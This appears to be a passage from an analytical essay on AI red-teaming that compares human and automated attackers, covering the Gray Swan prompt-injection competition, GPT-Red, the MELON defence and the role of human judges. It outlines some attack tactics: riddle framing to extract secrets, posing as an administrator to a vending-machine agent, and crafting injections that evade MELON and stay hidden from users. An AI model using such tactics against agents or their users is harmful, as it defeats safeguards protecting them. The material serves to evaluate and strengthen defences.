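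This procedure counts someone who gives up after three messages as a manual failure, so it partly measures persistence. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, while manual sessions averaged 8.0. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, 8 attempts would have a 4% chance of at least one success and 472 attempts would have a 91% chance, even if no attacker learned anything. The actual gap is much smaller, partly because people who worked by hand could return for several sessions.

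Users also chose whether to automate. Mulla and colleagues report that 5.2% of users did so, but that figure matches the share of user–challenge pairs that were automated (347 of roughly 6,600). People who can write a script may be better attackers to begin with, which would make automation look more effective than it is. But they have little reason to write one for a challenge they can solve in five minutes, so scripts appear more often on hard challenges, which would have the opposite effect. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge this second selection effect.

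The table groups 18 of the 30 challenges by type. It gives the lowest and highest success rates in each group, in percent.

| Type of challenge | Number | By hand | With scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract a secret from the model's instructions | 6 | 43–71 | 50–100 |
| Make the model produce a given text | 4 | 52–95 | 72–100 |
| Extract a secret despite a limit on reply length | 3 | 9–75 | 0–88 |
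| Reach protected data in a database | 2 | 0–41 | 25–50 |
| Make an agent run forbidden commands | 3 | 4–8 | 6–75 |

Scripts had the higher success rate in 25 of the 30 challenges, but many of their rates are based on only a handful of people. The 75% in the last row is about three successes out of four, and the 25% for one of the database challenges is about one out of four. In the other database challenge, about 22 people used scripts and half of them succeeded, while none of the four or so who worked by hand did.

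Mulla and colleagues conclude that scripts are best for systematic exploration and that people sometimes do better on challenges that call for creativity. Their examples fit this conclusion. One user extracted a secret in 12 messages by turning the request into a riddle, while one script needed 614 attempts to access a protected database table. But they contradict themselves on speed, describing scripts as faster on systematic challenges in one place and slower in another. They also give a typical time for solving the second database challenge by hand, although their table of results shows that nobody did.

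The paper reports that many scripts adjusted their attacks in response to the target's output. It does not compare them with scripts that ignored the output, so it can't show whether the adjustments helped.

### GPT‑Red and the 2025 injection challenge

The first strong result for an automated attacker working alone came in July 2026, when OpenAI tested GPT‑Red on scenarios from a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes that competition, which the security firm Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with a $40,000 prize pool. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, whose names were hidden. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final message to the user.

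The results depend heavily on whether testers count successful attempts or scenarios with at least one success. Against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, people succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts, but at least one person succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant, people succeeded in 8.5% of attempts and in all 37 scenarios.

OpenAI removed the human attacks from the scenarios and had its own models write new ones against GPT‑5.1. With a single attack and no access to the target, GPT‑5.5 had about the same average success rate as the human red-teamers. GPT‑5.5 did much better when it could try drafts on the target first, and GPT‑Red did better still. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT‑Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

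It isn't clear what the 13% measures. It almost certainly isn't the share of scenarios in which anyone succeeded, because the lowest such share for any model was 35%, for Claude Opus 4.5. It is also higher than the success rate per attempt against any of the 13 models. OpenAI may have replayed saved human attacks against GPT‑5.1 and averaged the results. Gray Swan's collection holds up to nine successful attacks for each model and scenario, so most of them were written for models other than GPT‑5.1. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the collection, its success rate ranged from 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% against the weakest target.

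If that is where the 13% comes from, the comparison favors GPT‑Red, which could adjust each attack to GPT‑5.1, while the human attacks had mostly been adjusted to other targets. GPT‑5.1 also joined the competition only for its last wave, so people had less time to attack it than they had for most of the other models.

OpenAI cautions that the result does not mean GPT‑Red is better than people in general, since people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that it would miss. People and GPT‑Red also worked under different conditions. The right-hand column describes GPT‑Red's usual access during training, which may differ in detail from its access during the test.

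| | People in the competition | GPT‑Red |
|---|---|---|
| What they see of the task | The whole conversation so far | Usually the latest user message and the text to be altered |
| Feedback | The agent's response | Sometimes a full record of the agent's actions, with word probabilities and signals from judge models |
| Tools | A web page | A terminal in which it can write and run programs |
| Queries | As many as they care to make | A limited number |
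| Preparation | Their own experience and other people's ideas | Large-scale training against other OpenAI models |

The human red-teamers therefore had some advantages, including a fuller view of the task. But many had little experience. They worked for a chance at a prize and could leave at any time, whereas GPT‑Red worked on every scenario it was given.

GPT‑Red has also succeeded outside simulations. OpenAI gave it three goals to achieve against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office, such as getting the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. GPT‑Red practised on a simulated version, then achieved all three goals against the real agent, in one case by posing as an administrator. This shows that GPT‑Red can be dangerous in practice, but not that it is better than a person, because no human team tried the same goals.

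### What a fair comparison must fix

A tester has to decide whether to compare the automated attacker with a typical person, an expert or a crowd. In the Gray Swan competition, a few skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on the results. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group of near-identical successes, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Averaging over all participants hides how well such people did, while pooling their results reflects the best participant in each scenario.

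A compromise is to apply the pass@k formula from earlier to people instead of attempts, which gives the chance that a random group of a given size includes at least one person who succeeds. If 200 people try a scenario and ten succeed, a random person has a 5% chance, a random group of 20 has a 66% chance, and the whole crowd has a 100% chance. A tester can then compare one run of an automated attacker with one person, and 20 independent runs with a group of 20. This works only if people make a similar effort in every scenario, so the tester should assign scenarios rather than let participants choose.

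Limiting the number of attempts tends to favour human red-teamers, because a person may think for ten minutes before sending a message, while a model can write eight in seconds. Limiting time tends to favour models for the same reason. The number of attempts matters if the target's owner blocks users after repeated failures, and time matters if a developer has to finish testing before a release. The tester should record both attempts and time, and report success against each.

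Cost is harder to compare. The prize pool in the Gray Swan competition works out at about 15 cents per attempt, or $4.60 per successful attack. These figures leave out the cost of running the models and the website, and most of the labour was unpaid, so a company that hired experts for the same work would pay far more. GPT‑Red's cost per attack depends on whether the tester includes the cost of training it.

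Information about the target can matter as much as skill. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested its search against MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time with a harmless substitute for the user's request. If the agent takes the same actions both times, MELON treats them as the result of an injected instruction and blocks them. On one open model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence. When the researchers gave it full details of how MELON works, it quickly wrote attacks that took effect only in the real run, and its success rate rose to 95%. Giving such details to only the human or only the automated attackers could decide a close comparison between them.

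Finally, human and automated attackers need the same goal and the same judge. OpenAI's comparison is fair only if its copy of the scenarios also required attacks to stay hidden from the user. The tester should also measure the judge's error rates separately for human and automated attacks.

### Better adaptation or more success?

The 2025 study's automated attacker was a general model inside a search program, while OpenAI's was a more recent model with large-scale training in red teaming. That is probably the main reason for OpenAI's better result, but the two studies also used different human baselines. The 2025 study's main result compares one run of the search with a whole crowd. If it had used the average participant, the search might well have won, since it beat two of the three people who tried everything. If OpenAI had used the whole crowd, the human share would probably have been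 well above 13%, though perhaps still below 84%.

GPT‑5.5 matched the human average with a single attack, before it had received any reply from the target, so it can't have adapted within the scenario. A model can therefore reach this level through prior knowledge alone, and an attacker that beats people isn't necessarily better than they are at learning from replies.

Access to the target then raised GPT‑5.5's success rate, but that access gave it extra attempts as well as feedback. OpenAI's equal-budget experiment, described earlier, separated the two and found that feedback helped, though it used a different attacker and different scenarios and included no human red-teamers. In the earlier comparison, GPT‑Red outperformed GPT‑5.5 with the same number of queries, which could be because it learns more from each reply or because it starts with better attacks.

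The evidence that people adapt is no stronger. In the Gray Swan competition, the number of successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, as it would if people kept trying without learning. For several models, successes began to grow faster at some point, possibly when somebody found an effective attack and reused it. But the totals combine newcomers with experts and easy scenarios with hard ones, so individuals could have improved a lot without changing the overall trend.

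To find out whether people or models adapt better, a tester would have to compare how each performs with and without feedback. These success rates, in percent, are invented.

| Attacker | Without replies | With replies | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Automated attacker | 60 | 70 | 10 |

Here the automated attacker finds more weaknesses, but the human red-teamers gain more from feedback. A developer who wants the longest list of weaknesses should use the automated attacker. A developer who expects a new kind of target, on which prior knowledge will be less useful, might have more reason to hire human red-teamers.

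The version without replies is harder to run with people, because they can't forget their earlier attempts as a restarted model does. The tester could ask each person to write ten different messages before seeing any reply, and give the model the same instructions, so that both know what they have already tried. Different people should do the version with replies, so that nobody carries over what they learned from the other version. None of these studies included a no-reply condition for people, so they don't measure how much a skilled red-teamer gains from reading the target's replies.

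## Which judgements do human red-teamers still make?

People still make most of the decisions around an attack: what to look for, what counts as harm, how serious a finding is and when to stop. *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), from the software security foundation OWASP, lists exploitation as one of eight phases, alongside others such as planning and impact assessment. Models now take part in all four decisions, and some systems need little more than a goal from a person. Anyone testing whether a model adapts has to record which decisions the model made and which ones people made, because people can also adapt the exercise in response to results.

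### Four decisions about one finding

Suppose an online pharmacy runs a support chatbot. An attacker poses as a customer and gives that customer's email address, and the chatbot lists the customer's last five orders. A red-teaming model could have found this attack without help, but the pharmacy would still have to make four decisions.

A person first had to decide to look for leaks of customer data. If the exercise had covered only offensive language, nobody would have tried this attack. A person also chose whom the attacker should imitate. A stranger might know only a customer's name, while a former partner might know the email address, postcode and date of birth.

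Then somebody has to decide whether the reply is harmful. If the pharmacy lets its staff discuss orders with anyone who gives the right email address, the chatbot followed the rules, and the rules may be the problem. The chatbot may also have invented the orders. A program can check the orders against the database, but it can't determine how much proof of identity the pharmacy should require.

The severity of a finding depends on facts outside the transcript. Few customers would mind if an attack revealed that they had bought toothpaste and plasters, but revealing a purchase of HIV medication or a pregnancy test could put someone in danger. The finding is also worse if the attack works on every account.

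Finally, the tester has to decide when to stop. One success proves that the leak exists. Finding out how often the attack works and whether it also exposes home addresses takes more queries, which the tester then can't use on other scenarios.

### The case that people remain necessary

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe the work of Microsoft's red team and advise testers to start from the damage a system could do where people use it, then work backwards to possible attacks. The same model is much riskier when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing, so testers cannot choose scenarios by looking at the model alone. They also point out that benchmarks measure only harms already defined. As models became more persuasive, for example, the team connected one to speech software to see whether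 it could run a scam by voice.

Some failures don't require an attack. For *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), another Microsoft project, more than 100 disabled people took part in workshops about harms they had noticed. A model may tell a blind person to check an egg by touching the hot pan, or give someone who is afraid to leave the house a full list of what could go wrong outside. Ordinary questions about situations like these led to harmful replies 13.9% of the time. The workshops produced scenarios that standard safety tests leave out, but Kim and colleagues did not ask a model for disability harms, so we don't know how many it would have suggested.

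Law and culture also affect what counts as harm. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets. One was working abroad and could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between the two countries. Two were unsure whether a model that reproduces song lyrics has violated copyright. None of the 22 had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming, so a human judge doesn't necessarily have the relevant knowledge.

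The evidence on whether models behave differently across languages is mixed. Another participant in the interviews asked a model in English and Chinese whether using a phone for a long time would harm their eyesight. The English answer was harsh and sarcastic, while the Chinese one told them not to worry. But when Microsoft's red team tested the company's Phi-3.5 models, whose later training was only in English, refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that languages with less training data need more study.

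The need for expert knowledge is a more convincing reason to keep human judges. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that models can recognise hate speech but are less reliable at assessing specialised content in medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, so their team has brought in specialists. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a similar practice at Scale AI, where cybersecurity experts judge whether software built by a coding agent is dangerous.

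Scale's graders give each conversation two scores. They rate the user's request before reading the reply, because a dangerous reply can make an innocent question look malicious. Then they rate how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm. A working scanner for security holes is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. People wrote these rules, but a language model decided which replies were violations when Scale compared six models on 1,849 prompts.

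All these organisations have an interest in the conclusion. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the value of their own jobs, at a company that sells the products they test. Scale sells red teaming to AI developers, businesses and governments, so it benefits if these customers believe they need experts.

Microsoft also launched the External Red Team Alliance in July 2026. According to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, the company has made gifts to 18 university labs on six continents and is building a network of specialists in particular languages, cultures and technical fields. In the announcement, Microsoft calls outside expertise essential in many cases but gives no example of a failure that outsiders found and its own team missed. Pistorius (2026) reports that one of the labs, at the University of Washington, received $25,000. The gifts are unrestricted,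 so the labs can choose their research, but Microsoft still gains goodwill among people who might criticise its products.

These accounts credibly describe what experienced red-teamers do, but none includes a test of a model on the same brief to show what it would have missed.

### The case for leaving more to models

Human judges often disagree, even when they are experts. In *DisaBench*, four people with relevant expertise and experience of disability judged 525 replies, with two people judging each one. The two judges disagreed on 143 replies (27.2%). A fifth person settled these cases and called 57 of them harmful, which made the overall harm rate 23.6%. That rate could have ranged from about 13%, if the fifth person had called every disputed reply safe, to 40%, if they had called every one harmful.

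Agreement was lowest on replies that might express pity, with a kappa of 0.09, barely better than chance, and much higher on physical harm. Other studies also find that people agree on clear cases. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), overall agreement was 0.80 on a similar scale, although it fell to 0.53 for replies from Claude Sonnet 3.5. When raters in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) disagreed, they were usually one step apart on the harm scale. But *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.55 on mostly borderline prompts taken from a safety classifier's mistakes. If a model handles the easy cases and passes the rest to people, they will mainly see borderline cases like these.

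Irrelevant details can also influence people's judgements. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes harm ratings that differed by 100 points between prompts with the same dangerous content but different wording. Those are extreme cases and don't show how common the problem is. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women gave images higher average harm ratings than men did, so a measured harm rate can depend on whom the tester recruits.

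People also tire, and the material can be distressing. Kim and colleagues limited rating sessions to 60–90 minutes. None of these studies measured how much raters' accuracy falls over a session, but a model can process every transcript under the same conditions.

Researchers also don't always use the judgement that people are supposed to provide. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Many of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left it to the scoring model. One of the researchers also labelled 1,040 replies by hand and noticed the limits of their own knowledge. A person who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about a country they don't know.

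A model that applies a rubric consistently may still apply it differently from another model. *X-AgentRed* (2026) compares two judges, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on the same scenarios. When the target was GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 found harm in 46.0% of scenarios and GPT-5.6 found it in 23.6%. Only one of them found harm in 30.4%. Opus 5 reported more harm than GPT-5.6 for three of the four targets, and the exception was another Claude model. Each judge may be lenient towards its own family, but four targets are too few to tell.

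Agents can also plan more of the exercise. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) describes a system that writes its own scenarios for testing personal agents, using 108 combinations of nine kinds of risk and twelve attack strategies. Without guidance, a generator tends to return to a few familiar combinations, so the system uses past experience to explore others. It can choose which combinations to try next, but the researchers supplied the risks and strategies. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) examines 12 popular open-source agents that attack computer systems and can run without a person. These agents show how far developers have automated the work, but they don't show whether agents choose the most important things to test.

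Disagreement is a good reason not to treat one person's verdict as the truth, but a weaker reason to replace people with models. Two disabled people may disagree about a reply because it would hurt one of them and not the other. A model that always gives the same verdict is more consistent, but it hides that disagreement. In the pharmacy example, a tester wants consistency once the company has decided what proof of identity it requires. Models are therefore better suited to applying an agreed rule than to deciding what the rule should be.

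### How people and models divide the work

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) divides the parts of an exercise into three levels: automated, done by people with help from an agent, and reserved for people. The researchers, some of whom work at eBay, applied this to chatbots that give shopping advice. One agent suggests tests, another points out possible failures and a third drafts the report. The human tester chooses what to send, decides whether the chatbot has failed and approves the report. A fourth agent combines the reports for the company's staff.

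When 71 people tried the task with and without the agents, their attack success rate averaged 14.2% with help and 4.0% without it. The agents' suggestions introduced people to new strategies but sometimes narrowed what they tried afterwards. The study didn't test the agents alone, so it doesn't show how much the people added. It also tested the agents only together, so the improvement could have come from any of them.

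People often accepted the agents' verdicts and draft reports with few changes. The workflow reserves the final judgement for a person, but that person may simply approve the model's verdict. A tester can check this by inserting verdicts known to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers correct.

Dreadnode's agent does more by itself. It chooses and runs the attacks, and grades each finding by its score and the type of harm. The operator can change any grade, and the software recalculates the totals. In a test of Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, the agent ran 674 attacks in about three hours and reported 232 critical findings. Dheekonda and colleagues say that human judgement shifts to deciding what to test and which risks are acceptable.

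In an interview for Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dreadnode's Dheekonda said that skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, social engineering that depends heavily on context, and new kinds of target. This is an informed opinion, because Dreadnode has not formally compared its agent with experts. Dheekonda has a commercial interest in the agent, but the opinion goes against that interest.

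The Llama Scout results show why a person should review the findings. The paper reports an attack success rate of 85%, which matches 573 findings from 674 attacks. But only 401 attacks produced a full jailbreak and 20 a partial one, or 62% of the total. The system graded 152 findings as low severity, which is exactly the number left over, so it apparently counted 152 refusals as successes. A reviewer who discarded them would lower the success rate by 23 points, even though the attacks were the same.

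### Crediting adaptation to the person or the model

Decisions a person makes before the first query can change the results considerably, although they do not count as adaptation within a scenario. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote them for three kinds of harm, at three levels of detail. They gave the resulting 45 sets of instructions to the same attacker, which used the method of Chao and colleagues, and analysed 20,812 attacks on five targets.

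A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target. Those changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%. Both estimates are rough because they come from only three kinds of harm and five targets. Naming a different harm also changes the attacker's goal, and some goals are easier than others. Instructions with example attacks had a higher success rate (21.7% against 14.4%), but each template either always or never included examples, so other differences between the templates may explain the gap.

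A tester should therefore give the attacker the same instructions with and without feedback, and publish those instructions. The person who wrote them deserves some credit for both success rates, but not for the gain from feedback. That gain may still depend on the instructions, since good advice at the start can leave the attacker with less to learn.

Decisions that a person makes after seeing results are a bigger problem. Suppose an attacker succeeds half the time in every scenario, with or without feedback. If a pilot runs each scenario once with feedback and once without, about a quarter of the scenarios will by chance show a success with feedback and a failure without it. If the tester keeps only those scenarios because they seem informative, the pilot shows a gain of 100 percentage points, although the true gain is zero. The tester has to choose the scenarios before the pilot, or run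 the chosen ones again and discard the pilot results.

An operator's decisions about when to stop can also distort the result, because extra attempts raise the success rate even without adaptation. An operator who lets the attacker continue wherever it seems close to success gives it both more attempts and a human judgement about where to use them. The repetition baseline therefore needs the same number of attempts in each of the same scenarios.

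A reviewer can also create an apparent gain by discarding weak findings. Suppose a judge model reports 40 successes in 100 scenarios for each version of the attacker. A reviewer who expects adaptation to work rejects 4 successes from the version with feedback and 12 from the version without it. The success rates become 36% and 28%, and the eight-point gain comes entirely from the reviewer. Hiding which version produced each finding prevents this. If the reviewer changes the rubric partway through, the tester should rescore all the earlier replies.

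The hardest case is when an operator reads the target's replies and tells the attacker what to try next. The tester can show the replies to the attacker, the operator, both or neither, keeping the query budget the same. An operator who can't see the replies writes all their directions in advance. These success rates, in percent, are invented.

| | Operator doesn't see replies | Operator sees replies |
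|---|---|---|
| Attacker doesn't see replies | 38 | 47 |
| Attacker sees replies | 45 | 58 |

The operator and the attacker together gain 20 points from seeing the replies. The attacker's own gain is 7 points when the operator can't see them and 11 when the operator can. The operator's gain is 9 points when the attacker can't see them and 13 when it can. A tester who wants to divide the credit can average each pair, which gives the attacker 9 points and the operator 11, and these add up to the full 20. But only the 7-point gain measures what the attacker can do with the replies when the operator isn't reacting to them too.

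The operator's directions may also help for reasons unrelated to the target's replies, such as reminding the attacker of its goal. To check this, the tester can replay directions that the operator wrote during a different scenario. If these work equally well, the operator gave useful general advice but did not adapt it to the target.
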